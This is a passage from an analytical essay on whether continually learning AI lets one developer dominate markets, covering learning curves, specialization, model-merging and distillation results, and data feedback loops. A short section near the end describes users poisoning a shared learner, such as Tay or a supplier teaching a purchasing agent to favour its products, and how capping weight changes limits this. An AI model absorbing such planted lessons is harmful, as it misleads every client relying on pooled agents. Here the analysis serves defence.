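These estimates are somewhat indirect, because Irwin and Klenow had no figures for individual firms' costs and inferred them from prices and market shares, using an assumption about how the firms competed. They also could not tell how knowledge passed between firms. Engineers may have spread it by changing jobs or talking to one another, and firms may have paid for some of it through joint ventures. An AI developer might find it easier than a chipmaker to keep its experience private, because an AI lawyer can't move to a competitor as an engineer can.

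Evidence from the chip industry also suggests that experience can go out of date. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms without production experience entered and five others left. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning routinely carried over between generations of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Gruber also found significant spillovers between firms, although EPROM makers learned mostly from their own production.

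For continual learners, the comparable event would be the arrival of a better underlying model. If a developer could transfer its AI lawyer's years of experience to the new model, it would keep its lead. Otherwise, the leader and its rivals would have to start learning litigation again at about the same time. The leader might still have its customers and case records, but it would have lost much of what Sutskever expected to deter rivals.

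### The fields nobody has entered yet

All of this concerns fields that someone already occupies. Patel asked about fields that nobody has entered, at a time when only one company has a continually learning AI. Sutskever's argument gives that company no reason to stay out of them.

In the earlier example, an empty field costs $1 billion to master and brings in $3 billion, which makes it as attractive to the first developer as to a latecomer. If there were ten such fields, a developer that entered only litigation would make a profit of $2 billion, while one that entered all ten would make $20 billion. Rivals that later built their own learners would face a leader with sunk costs in every field, and the threat of a price war would discourage those rivals from entering any field.

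The learning curve further weakens Sutskever's argument, because diminishing returns in one field push a company towards another. After the leader has put 1,024 units of effort into litigation, another 1,024 would lower its error rate from 10.7 to 8.6 percent of the initial level. The same effort in a new field would lower the error rate there from 100 to 10.7 percent of its initial level.

Competition can reverse this. Suppose two developers start at the same time in two fields, and each can gather 1,024 units of experience in total. If both split their effort equally, each reduces its error rate to 13.4 percent of the initial level in both fields and faces an equally good competitor in each. If each takes a different field, it reduces its error rate there to 10.7 percent and has no competitor, so they should specialize. With the same learning curve, a developer that starts alone should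 probably enter both fields, because its systems would be nearly as good as a specialist's and it would have twice as many customers.

The first developer might still leave some fields empty. It could run short of compute, or of people to sign contracts, obtain licences and deal with regulators in every industry at once. A single model might also lose some of its skill in one field while learning another. When Patel raised the idea of instances learning every job, before they discussed profits, Sutskever said that the world is "really big" and that its parts move at different speeds. This is perhaps the closest he came to explaining why one company would not quickly fill every field.

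But slow learning alone doesn't protect the empty fields, because a developer can learn several fields at once. While its AI lawyer waits perhaps two years to learn whether a strategy won a case, its AI engineer can be learning chip design. Slow learning would help rivals if it gave them time to build their own learners, or if each field needed so much of the developer's money and management that the developer had to enter fields one at a time. If a $1 billion investment returned $3 billion, investors would presumably provide the money, but management may be harder to expand.

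### Why people specialize

Sutskever's student would become a programmer or a doctor, as a young person does. People have good reasons to choose one profession, but several of those reasons have to do with the limits of a single human body and lifetime.

*Specialization and Human Capital* (Rosen, 1983) emphasized that the investment needed to learn a skill is fixed, however much a person later uses it. If a skill takes 1,000 hours to learn and a person uses it for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, learning adds 50 percent to the time spent. Over 40,000 hours, or twenty years, it adds only 2.5 percent. Somebody who split those 40,000 hours equally among twenty such skills would have to study for 20,000 hours, so most people do better to pick one skill and keep using it.

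An AI developer that pays for 1,000 hours of learning can copy the result. If 10,000 instances each use the skill for 2,000 hours, the learning adds 0.005 percent to the time they spend working. A human surgeon's training also goes unused while she does her accounts, whereas one AI instance can perform surgery while another does the accounts. The fixed cost of learning surgery therefore gives an AI company no reason to avoid accounting.

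People also specialize because there is more to know than there used to be. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation of innovators has more to learn before contributing. Innovators respond by studying for longer, narrowing their expertise and working in teams. The burden is heavy because every person starts from nothing. An AI that has mastered a field doesn't retire, so its developer doesn't need to train a replacement from scratch. Growing knowledge would still make each field harder to master, but it would limit an AI far less than a human lifespan limits a person.

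The most useful comparison comes from Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. They assume that workers start out identical and become different only through what they learn, which would also be true of instances of one model. A team of n workers divides a job into n parts, and each worker gets better by concentrating on one part. The workers also have to fit their parts together. They may misinform each other, shirk because each gets only a small share of the proceeds, or refuse to cooperate unless they get a larger one. Becker and Murphy count all of these as coordination costs, and net output per worker is

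y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β.

H is general knowledge, A is the level of technology, λ sets the cost of coordination, and γ, θ and β determine how strongly each factor matters. Because β is greater than θ, the costs eventually grow faster than the benefits.

For example, let θ be ½ and β be 1, and choose A·H^γ and λ so that y = 10√n − n. The best team then has 25 members, who each produce 25 units, compared with 9 for someone working alone. Either halving the cost of coordination or doubling A·H^γ raises the best team size to 100, so greater knowledge and easier coordination both make more specialization worthwhile.

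Coordination still takes effort even when skills can be copied, because two instances with different experience have to pass work to each other and can misunderstand each other. If instances coordinate more easily than people do, AI workers could specialize more than human workers ever have.

But Becker and Murphy's teams can belong to one company or to several. For example, a firm that makes door panels for General Motors is on the team that makes the car. Becker and Murphy expect work to stay inside a company when the company can coordinate it more cheaply than the market can. Instances with the same owner have no reason to hold out for a larger share of the profits, and their developer can make them keep records in the same form. Separate AI companies would have to negotiate prices and decide how much to reveal to each other. On these grounds, a single developer with many specialized systems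 has an advantage.

Becker and Murphy also give some reasons to expect the opposite. They ask why the pin factories of Adam Smith's England did not combine, since a larger factory could have divided the work more finely. Combining them may have cost more than it gained. They endorse Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices help people use knowledge that no central authority has, and observe that firms in the centrally planned economies were large and did far too much for themselves. A developer trying to run AI workers in every industry might have similar trouble. Software can give the developer fuller reports than a factory manager could, but the developer would still have to decide which of a million projects deserved more compute.

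Customers may not want narrow expertise either. Most children's doctors don't specialize in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Becker and Murphy see more specialization for diseases that take a lot of knowledge to treat, such as cancer. A company that doesn't know why its sales fell is in a similar position to the parents, and may prefer a supplier that can look at its prices, software and contracts, even if there is a better AI for each.

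Human specialists also differ from the AI specialists in Sutskever's forecast in that they have plenty of competitors. Becker and Murphy point out that any large city has many people with essentially the same specialized skills, including children's doctors in the same practice. One surgeon can only do so many operations, so a city needs dozens, and patients can choose between them. But one company's AI surgeon could in principle serve everybody.

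### Niches and generalists in nature

Sutskever said that competition produces specialization in evolution as well as in markets, and ecologists have a well-developed account of how this happens. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in the same tubes on the same food. One species consistently died out. When Gause combined the losing species with a third one that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Ecologists call the first result competitive exclusion. Two species that depend on the same resources in the same way can't coexist indefinitely, because the one that uses them slightly better will replace the other. Species that live together for long therefore tend to differ in what, where or when they eat, and ecologists say each has its own niche.

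In the standard mathematical model, two species can coexist only if each holds back its own growth more than it holds back the other's. Suppose each species could reach a population of K if it lived alone, and let c be how much a member of one species crowds a member of the other, where 1 means as much as one of its own kind would. If a few members of one species arrive among K members of the other, they face as much crowding as cK of their own kind would cause. Their numbers grow only if cK is less than K, so c must be less than 1. If K is 1,000 and c is 0.6, the newcomers face the crowding of 600 of their own kind, so their numbers grow, and the two populations settle at 625 each.

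An animal species often limits its own growth more than that of other species, because its members want the same food and nesting places. Once there are too many owls for the available mice, the extra owls starve because they can't live on what ducks eat. An AI company can also run out of customers in a field such as litigation, but it can then use its computers to run AI doctors and pay for their training with the income from litigation. Success in one field makes it easier for the company to enter the next, so the limit that leaves room for other species is much weaker for AI companies.

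Nature also has successful generalists. Suppose an animal specialized for one of two habitats scores 1 there and 0.3 in the other, while a generalist scores 0.8 in both. If animals have to split their time equally between the habitats, the specialist averages 0.65 and loses to the generalist, but it wins if it can stay in the habitat that suits it. The outcome also depends on how much the generalist gives up. A generalist that scored 0.6 in both habitats would lose in either case, and one that scored 1 in both would never lose.

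Specialized AI companies would similarly do better where customers could easily send each task to the right supplier, and worse where tasks came mixed together. They would also need breadth to make a general learner somewhat worse at individual tasks, just as a beak shaped for cracking seeds is poor at catching insects. Humans largely avoided this tradeoff. They spread to the Arctic, deserts and rainforests by learning how to live in each place and teaching their children, rather than by evolving a different body for each environment. Sutskever modelled his learner on people, who are extreme generalists.

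The evolution of finches in the Galápagos suggests that one developer might fill the empty fields with its own specialists. The finches that Charles Darwin collected there descend from a single species that came from the American mainland. It had few other land birds to compete with, and its descendants evolved different beaks for eating seeds, insects and cactus. Competition and varied food produced specialists, as Sutskever would expect, but they all came from one lineage. Separate finch species cannot freely exchange useful genes, whereas a developer would still own all its specialized systems and might be able to combine what they had learned.

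Such a developer might be organized more like a honeybee colony. Becker and Murphy mention that workers in a colony divide their tasks by age, though less so in smaller colonies. The bees specialize, but the whole colony shares the food they bring back and competes with other colonies as a unit. A developer with AI lawyers, doctors and engineers would be like the colony, however narrow each system was.

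## Combining what many instances have learned

Patel's case for a single winner includes the technical claim that a developer could combine what its AI has learned as a lawyer, an accountant and a chip designer in one model. He made this claim before he interviewed Sutskever. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a commentary on an essay Patel published in mid-2025, quotes him as saying that AI able to learn on the job might bring a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if algorithms stopped improving. The explosion would come simply from "amalgamating the on-the-job experience of all the copies".

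A week after the interview came out, Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* about billions of human-like intelligences that could "copy and merge all their learnings". The researcher Beren Millidge had suggested to him that agents with a common core of general ability might each learn one job, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model that would absorb it in batches.

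Even so, Patel did not expect the first developer to dominate the market. He thought continual learning would arrive gradually and rivals would copy each step. He also expected diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal from their work and the next thousand learning less.

No current AI learns like a human, so researchers can't test the claim directly. But they have spent much of 2025 and 2026 combining ordinary models and agents, using five main methods.

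### Retraining on everyone's records

The most direct method is to train one model on logs from every instance. Each instance records the request, the steps it took and the client's corrections, and the developer discards the bad logs before training. Legal and medical logs go into the same training run, so each adjustment to the weights has to suit both kinds of work. The model learns only from what was logged, so it misses things like what the client said on the phone afterwards.

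Retraining costs more as the logs accumulate. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills learned by trial and error are especially expensive to retrain, because the developer has to keep the old practice environments and graders running.

A developer could save money by training the current model on the new logs alone, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after a model learns later ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for online shops, and following instructions, in that order. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 6.5 to 25.8 percent during the first stage, but was down to 6.0 percent after the customer service stage.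 Its search score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 during the customer service stage. Both skills partly recovered during the last stage, for reasons that are not obvious.

Learning one subject can also help with another. The mathematics stage raised the search score from 13.3 to 22.0 before the model had done any search training.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. *LiT* (2026) followed models through eight tasks in sequence. By the end, one model's score on a meetings task had fallen to 16.3 with a standard method but was still 57.9 with the paper's proposed method.

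Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already updates a shared model, Composer, from its users' work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said his team looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with what Composer did, trains on them, and ships a new version every few hours. Most of Composer's training still happens in simulation. The model can try a simulated task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but it gets only one attempt with a real user, who may leave if it goes badly.

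### Adding or averaging weight changes

A developer can also let each instance update its own weights and then combine the updates. Subtracting the original weights from an instance's new ones gives a list of changes, which researchers call a task vector. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and τ₁ to τₖ are the task vectors of k instances, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ).

Setting λ to 1 adds the changes, and setting it to 1/k averages them. A model with two weights can show the difference.

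| Legal instance's change | Medical instance's change | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first row, the two instances changed different weights. Adding keeps both changes in full, while averaging halves them. In the second row, they learned the same thing, so averaging gives the right result and adding overshoots. With a hundred such instances, adding would move the weight by 200. In the third row, the changes cancel, and the merged model has learned nothing from either instance. *USA* (2026) explains that merging handles each weight separately, so nothing elsewhere in the network makes up for the loss.

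Real networks have billions of weights and rarely match the first row. According to *SAFE-Merge* (2026), changes that models learn independently seldom separate neatly, and adding them together can cause destructive interference. Even changes to different weights can interfere, because the weights act together when the network runs.

This method costs almost nothing, since it needs no further training, and it sometimes works well. In the largest experiment, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They did this with base models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and built 10,866 merged models from different combinations. They then measured how badly each merged model predicted text, averaged over the subjects. For a base model of size N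 and k specialists, the error followed the curve

L = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b),

where L∞ is a floor that the error approaches, A sets how much there is to gain from adding specialists, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80 percent of the second term, and going from five to nine removes only another 9 percent. Larger models had a lower floor and needed fewer specialists to get near it. Merging came close to the performance of a single model trained on all the subjects.

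This average result seems encouraging for Patel, but it doesn't show what happens to each specialist. When a developer averages k models, each model's changes are divided by k. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' mathematical account, the floor depends on the average of all the specialists' changes. Averaging therefore preserves what many instances have learned in common but weakens what only one has learned. That may be fine for a thousand management consultants who keep learning the same lessons, but it is much worse for one lawyer and one chip designer, whose fields are also further apart than algebra and geometry.

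Training specialist models for longer can make the model merged from them less accurate. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image-recognition specialists trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0 percent accuracy on their own tasks, while those trained for 256 steps averaged 88.4 percent. But merging the specialists trained for 256 steps produced models about 3 percent more accurate than merging those trained for 2,048. Language models showed the same pattern.

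A developer could respond by merging often, before its instances drift apart. In a 2026 essay on agent swarms, Pathways AI imagines giving everyone a learning agent and repeatedly merging the agents' weights. It says that averaging often recovers a large fraction of the separate models' performance. But each merged model is the starting point for the next, so damage at any stage can build up, as *BACAM* (2026) notes.

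### Distilling specialists into one model

Distillation copies a specialist's behavior rather than its weights. The developer first trains a specialist model in each field, then trains a single student model to learn from all of them. As the student writes an answer to a legal problem, the legal specialist computes its own probabilities for each possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's. For a medical problem, the medical specialist is the teacher.

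The quantity that training reduces is usually the divergence

D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the student's probability for a word, q is the specialist's, and the sum runs over the possible words. If the student gives two words even odds and the specialist gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.51. It is zero when they agree.

In distillation, the student model finds its own arrangement of weights, so it can learn from two specialists even if their weight changes would have cancelled out when combined. But the student doesn't learn whatever the practice problems don't bring out. A legal specialist that has learned to handle a rare kind of fraud can't pass on that skill unless some problem involves that fraud.

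AI developers already use the method. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five specialists this way, because averaging their weights tended to improve performance in one field at the expense of another. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve with 250 billion weights each. Each problem goes to only one specialist, so the computing needed for teaching depends on the number of problems, not the number of specialists. A developer with 867 specialists would presumably need more problems, but only one specialist would have to mark each problem.

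In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model. The starting model averaged 70.10 across the six fields, and the specialists averaged 73.67, each in its own field. Averaging the weights gave 70.96, recovering about 24 percent of the specialists' gain, and the averaged model was worse than the starting model in two fields. The best way of combining weights recovered 42 percent, while basic distillation recovered only 30 percent.

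Their own version of distillation recovered 97 percent. The student started from the averaged weights and trained on problems that the specialists could solve but it couldn't, with every specialist given equal influence. A frozen copy of the student served as an additional teacher to keep it from drifting too far. Combining the six took 585 hours on a single graphics processor, which would cost less than $2,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, not including the cost of training the specialists.

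This is the best evidence that one model can absorb several specialists, although the specialists had gained only 3.57 points on average, so the student had a fairly small gap to close. All six specialists also started from the same model and shared its design. A single developer can easily arrange that for its own instances, but two rivals would have more trouble combining what their AIs knew.

Wang, Wang and colleagues got more mixed results on the four subjects from their forgetting experiment. The table shows each model's percentage score in each subject.

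| | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each subject | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| One model trained on the subjects in turn | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Averaged weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Further training on specialists' recorded work | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
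| Add-on modules with a router | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Distillation restored most of the performance in mathematics and search that sequential training had erased, but lowered the customer service score by about two points. Training on the specialists' recorded work did slightly better in mathematics and search but badly damaged performance in the other subjects. None of the methods in the table matched all four specialists.

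Distillation may soon require less computation. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in programming. It had each model answer a few hundred problems, then calculated new weights directly from how each had processed its correct answers. The combined model was more accurate on average than either specialized model.

### Sharing written notes

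Instances can also share what they learn by writing it down. An agent that has worked out how to cancel an order on an awkward website can write instructions for other agents to look up. The weights don't change, so learning a new skill doesn't overwrite an earlier one.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, gave agents a shared pool of such instructions but kept each user's preferences private. In tests with four underlying models, the pool raised the share of web navigation steps that agents got right by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, compared with agents that kept only their own notes. The agents had no notes of their own on the sites they were using, which is when other people's experience should help most. Letting agents see other users' preferences as well did not improve average performance.

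Notes are also portable. In *EpiCon* (2026), a bank of shared experience raised scores by an average of 3.2 points when a different underlying model used it. A developer could therefore keep its AI lawyer's notes when it switches to a new model. But a customer that owns the notes could give them to another developer.

The drawback, again, is that skill is hard to write down. Patel's mid-2025 essay compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next. The commentary replies that AI, unlike a saxophone student, can read an enormous number of instructions and retry a task from exactly the same state.

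The closest thing to a direct test of Patel's claim is *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which compares notes with changes to the weights. Thirty people each worked with AI agents on 20 tasks, either summarizing research papers or making charts. Agents that learned from one person became noticeably better at satisfying that person. The researchers then tried to combine what the agents had learned from five people in each group, and tested the result on new tasks.

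| Method of combining | Change in writing score | Change in chart score |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the notes | −2.7 | +1.1 |
| Retraining on everyone's records | −2.3 | +3.3 |
| Averaging the weight changes | +1.0 | +3.1 |

The changes are in percentage points compared with an agent that had learned from nobody. Combining the experience helped with charts, but two of the three methods made writing worse. With only five people, the ranking of the methods may not mean much. The difficulty of pooling their lessons, even within the same kind of work, is more informative.

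Notes also require more input, because the model has to reread them for every task. Agents that stored their lessons in their weights needed 63 percent less input for writing and 88 percent less for charts than agents that relied on notes.

### Add-on modules behind a router

The remaining method does very little combining. The developer freezes the main model and trains a module, a small set of extra weights, for each field. A router then selects which module to switch on for each task. Medical training doesn't change the legal module's weights, so that module keeps everything it has learned.

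Keeping the modules separate loses the benefit that one field might bring to another. If the medical module learns a better way to read statistics, the legal module doesn't improve. A malpractice case needs both modules, and the router may choose badly. The developer also has to store and maintain every module, and may have to retrain them all when it replaces the main model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues got their best overall results with a version of this method (the last row of the table of four subjects). They first trained the main model on good examples from all the subjects, then gave each subject its own module. In three of the four subjects, the system scored within about a point of the separate specialist.

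This may be enough for Patel's argument about the market, since one developer could own every module. The developer would lose only the extra speed that comes from carrying lessons between fields.

### Whether limited capacity favours specialized firms

Cassano gave another reason to keep fields separate. He compared a model to a storage drive, because its weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Cursor cared about one task, software engineering inside its own product, and wanted to use all of the model's space for that. He said this made Composer an order of magnitude cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus and other coding models.

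Such a limit must exist, but it isn't clear how soon it matters. Liang and colleagues fitted nearly everything that six specialist models had gained into a model no bigger than any one of them. A developer that runs out of room can also build a bigger model, and Wang, Gu and colleagues found that bigger models are easier to merge into. But a bigger model usually costs more to run, even when a customer only wants help with a spreadsheet.

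Sonya Huang, who was interviewing Cassano for Sequoia, objected that large general models had overtaken earlier small coding models. Cassano answered that the large models had also trained on a lot of code, so they were somewhat specialized themselves.

This is at most an argument for specialized models rather than specialized companies, because one company could own a small model for every field. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi 2.5, a freely available model with a trillion weights, which shows that a specialist can enter a field without first building a general model. But a company that wants to enter fifty fields could start from the same model.

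### A thousand instances in every occupation

Patel told Sutskever that having an AI learn every job in the economy seemed tractable for a company. The 2018 edition of the US government's Standard Occupational Classification lists 867 detailed occupations. If a developer assigned 1,000 instances to each occupation, and each instance worked a typical full-time schedule of 2,000 hours a year, the instances would work 2 million hours per occupation annually. A 40-year human career is about 80,000 hours, so each occupation would get the equivalent of 25 careers every year.

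The developer would need 867,000 instances running for a total of 1.73 billion hours a year. If each hour costs $1, as in the earlier example of a sole supplier, the annual bill is about $1.7 billion. Fewer than 200,000 instances could cover the same hours by running day and night. On these assumptions, a large company could easily afford the computing.

But 1,000 instances in their first year are equivalent to 25 experienced professionals only if they can pool what they learn. On the learning curve used earlier, where errors fall by 20 percent with each doubling of experience, an instance with perfect pooling would make about 11 percent as many errors as one that had learned alone. If only a tenth of the others' experience were useful, it would make 23 percent as many, so even quite poor pooling would be valuable.

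Pooling also helps with rare events. Something that happens once in 100,000 hours of work would come up about 20 times a year across the 1,000 instances, while a human professional would have a 45 percent chance of never seeing it in a career. Patel doubted that adding instances would keep helping forever, and asked whether the millionth AI consultant would come across something important that the other 999,999 had missed.

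The 867 occupations are also much broader than the jobs people do. The classification counts nearly all lawyers as one occupation, whether they defend murder suspects or draft wills. Patel himself stresses how much of a job is specific to the workplace. He gives the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, when each laboratory prepares its slides differently. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues found that about 70 percent of what one person wanted from an agent matched what most others wanted, and the rest was personal. An instance would have to learn the personal part again for each client, and some clients will not let a developer pool even the common part.

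Many of the occupations, such as roofing and dentistry, also involve physical work. Patel thinks a human-like learner would largely solve robotics, because people can quickly learn to do useful work by controlling existing robots remotely. If he is wrong, the developer's instances can work in only part of the economy.

### Feedback that cannot be hurried

Adding instances produces more experience per year, but each result still takes just as long to arrive. If a lawsuit takes two years, a developer that starts 1,000 lawsuits today will have 1,000 results in two years and almost none before then. It can try many strategies at once, but it has to wait for the results to learn which one to improve on, so it gets through only three rounds of trial and correction in six years. A programming instance whose tests finish in ten minutes could get through more than 300,000 rounds in that time.

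Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most skills need slow practice of this sort. For most jobs, he says, the text that models train on contains descriptions and advice rather than a record of somebody doing the work. Simulation can't make up for this when success depends on how customers or opponents will react, because nobody knows that until they react. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the plans are useless within minutes of starting.

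Reed argues against the idea that AI could become superintelligent by doing research inside a data centre, and he warns readers that his claims are "bombastic". He agrees with Patel that AI will have to learn by working throughout the economy. But he expects this to be laborious and expensive, and suggests that developers might conquer industries one by one. That would be a slower way to win the whole market than putting an instance in every job from the first day.

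Delayed feedback is sometimes less of a problem than the lawsuit example suggests. A lawyer can learn something about how a case is going from a judge's ruling on an early motion or an opponent's settlement offer, and Sutskever's ideal learner would be good at using such signs. Law firms also have records of old cases, but these would help less with a new strategy, since nobody knows how those cases would have gone if the lawyers had tried it.

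Slow feedback helps latecomers. A rival that enters litigation one year after the leader is only half a round behind, whereas the same delay in programming would put it more than 50,000 rounds behind. The leader would still learn more from each round because it has more cases, but the extra cases would not make a round finish sooner.

### The value of identical copies

Simple statistics supports Sutskever's remark that a million copies of one researcher would bring diminishing returns. Suppose each copy makes an estimate whose error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of n copies' estimates has an error variance of

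ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 0.82 with ten copies and 0.80 with a million. A million copies are therefore worth about as much as 1.25 independent thinkers.

The formula matters less for routine work, since a million copies can still do a million tax returns. Copies also become different by working in different jobs, but those that start out the same will tend to approach a new job in the same way and make similar mistakes, so 1,000 of them may explore fewer strategies than 1,000 people would. Each merge adds to the problem by making the instances identical again. A developer could keep some instances separate to preserve variety, but the instances would then share less of what they learn.

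Competing developers may supply some of that variety. Pathways AI says that many companies building products on AI models get better results by combining models from different developers, since one model can make up for another's weaknesses. If so, customers have a reason to use a second supplier even when the first is better at everything.

### When a user corrupts the shared model

Pooling spreads bad lessons as well as good ones. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day after users got it to post racist messages. Users might have more to gain from manipulating a continual learner. For example, a supplier could try to teach a company's purchasing agent that the supplier's products are the best. If that worked, pooling would spread the lesson to every other company's agent.

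The danger from a malicious user depends on how the developer pools what the instances learn. Suppose the developer averages the changes to one weight across 1,000 instances, and a user pushes one instance's change to 1,000. If the other changes are all zero, the average moves by 1. If the developer caps each change at 2, the same attack moves the average by only 0.002. A user with 100 accounts could still move it by 0.2.

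With shared notes, a single false instruction is enough to mislead every agent that looks it up. If modules are kept separate, corrupting the legal module does not affect the medical one. Distillation lets the developer test each specialist before training another model on its outputs, but testing may miss bad behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Stricter checks would also discard some of the most useful experience. An instance that has found a rare kind of fraud will report something that 999 others have never seen, but so will an instance that somebody has deceived. The developer would have to investigate before passing the lesson on, which takes time, especially in a field where the truth comes out only when a lawsuit ends.

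## When more use makes a better product

A developer that pools experience can use each customer's work to improve the product for the next. If the better product attracts more business, the developer has more experience to pool, and the cycle, called a data feedback loop, repeats. The loop matters to Patel's case because, if it stayed strong, it could turn a lead of a few months into control of a whole market.

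Many executives assume that their customer data works this way. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* reports that the economist Andrei Hagiu, who studies the question with Julian Wright, thinks they are "usually wrong". Hagiu and Wright were not writing about AI that learns a job the way an employee does, so their reasons need checking against that case.

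### Learning from one customer and learning from all of them

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright distinguish two kinds of learning. Google Maps learns across users, because data from every driver improves the traffic predictions that all drivers see. Google's Nest thermostat learns within users. It gets better at heating a home the way its occupants like, but this doesn't improve heating for other households.

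An AI worker would learn both general lessons and lessons about particular clients. If an AI lawyer finds that a certain judge rejects late filings, it can use that lesson for any client, but learning that one client hates long memos helps only with that client.

Suppose one developer serves 75 law firms, its rival serves 25, and a new law firm is choosing between them. If lessons carry over between clients, the larger developer can offer the new firm a product built on three times as much experience, and that advantage can attract every other firm that has yet to choose. If each AI lawyer learns only about its own client, neither developer has an advantage with the new firm. Existing clients become harder for a rival to win as the AI learns about them, but this protects the smaller developer's 25 clients as well as the larger one's 75, so learning within customers tends to preserve each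 developer's share of the market.

Hagiu and Wright model two firms that set prices in each period. A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has made sales, and f rises with N up to a ceiling. All customers want the same thing, so one firm sells to all of them in each period. With learning across users, the firm that sells in one period also sells in every later one.

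The same conditions determine the winner when learning is within users, since customers who return every period have a history with only one firm. But the winner earns less than it would if learning were pooled. Each customer knows they would be better off later if the losing firm understood their needs well enough to be a real alternative, so the winner has to charge less to keep them. When learning is pooled, a single customer's choice makes almost no difference to how good either product becomes, so the winner doesn't have to offer this discount.

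The two kinds together are more powerful than either alone. A customer that expects to be stuck with its supplier wants the product that other customers will pick, because it will improve fastest. Hagiu and Wright think Google search probably benefits from this even though anyone can switch to Bing for free. Customers' expectations can then decide which product wins, even if it is the worse one. If companies believed that one developer's AI workers would be the best in three years, they would have a reason to sign up now, and signing up would help make that belief true.

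Computing costs may also push developers towards pooling. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel points out that AI chips run efficiently only when many tasks use the same weights at once. He estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous tasks to run efficiently. A big company could keep that many instances busy on its own private version, but an individual with private weights might use computing power 100 times less efficiently. If personal lessons could be stored in small add-on modules instead of requiring changes to the whole model, most of this problem would be avoided.

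### When the loop tips a market

Suppose a leader has 300 units of experience and its rival has 100. If errors fall with experience n as n^(−b), the leader makes 3^(−b) times as many errors as the rival. That is about 10 percent fewer errors if b is 0.1, and about 28 percent fewer if b is 0.3, which is close to the learning curve used for memory chips.

Whether the leader's advantage in experience grows depends on how strongly customers respond to errors. Let k measure that response, so that if the rival makes r times as many errors as the leader, the leader gets r^k times as much new business. Since r is 3^b, the leader's new business is 3^(bk) times the rival's. If bk is less than 1, that ratio is below 3, and each year's work narrows the advantage. If bk is more than 1, the advantage grows, and the market tips toward the leader.

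The table shows what happens after a year in which the two companies do another 400 units of work between them.

| Rate at which errors fall (b) | Customers' response (k) | Leader's share of the new work | Leader's experience compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 55% | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 5 | 63% | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 2 | 66% | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 5 | 84% | 3.9 times |

The leader gets most of the new work in every row, but its share exceeds the 75 percent of experience it started with only in the last row. In the other rows, the two companies gradually become equal in experience. The market in Hagiu and Wright's model tips to one company so readily because all customers switch for the slightest advantage, as if k were infinite. Real customers don't all switch so easily, because they have different needs, old contracts and limited patience for comparing suppliers.

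The market also tips only if the rival has no good substitute for the leader's data. If both companies could train on another 1,000 units from public records or simulated cases, the leader would have 1,300 units and the rival 1,100. Even with b at 0.3, the leader would make only 5 percent fewer errors than the rival.

Diminishing returns can weaken the loop in two ways. First, the leader's advantage may become too small to matter. On this learning curve, a threefold lead in experience always means 28 percent fewer errors when b is 0.3. If the rival gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong, the leader gets 7.2 percent wrong. After both have gained 1,000 times as much experience, the rates are 1.3 and 0.9 percent, a difference of one error in nearly 300 tasks. Where mistakes do little harm, few customers would care about that difference, and k would fall. Second, errors may reach a floor, where more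 data brings no improvement.

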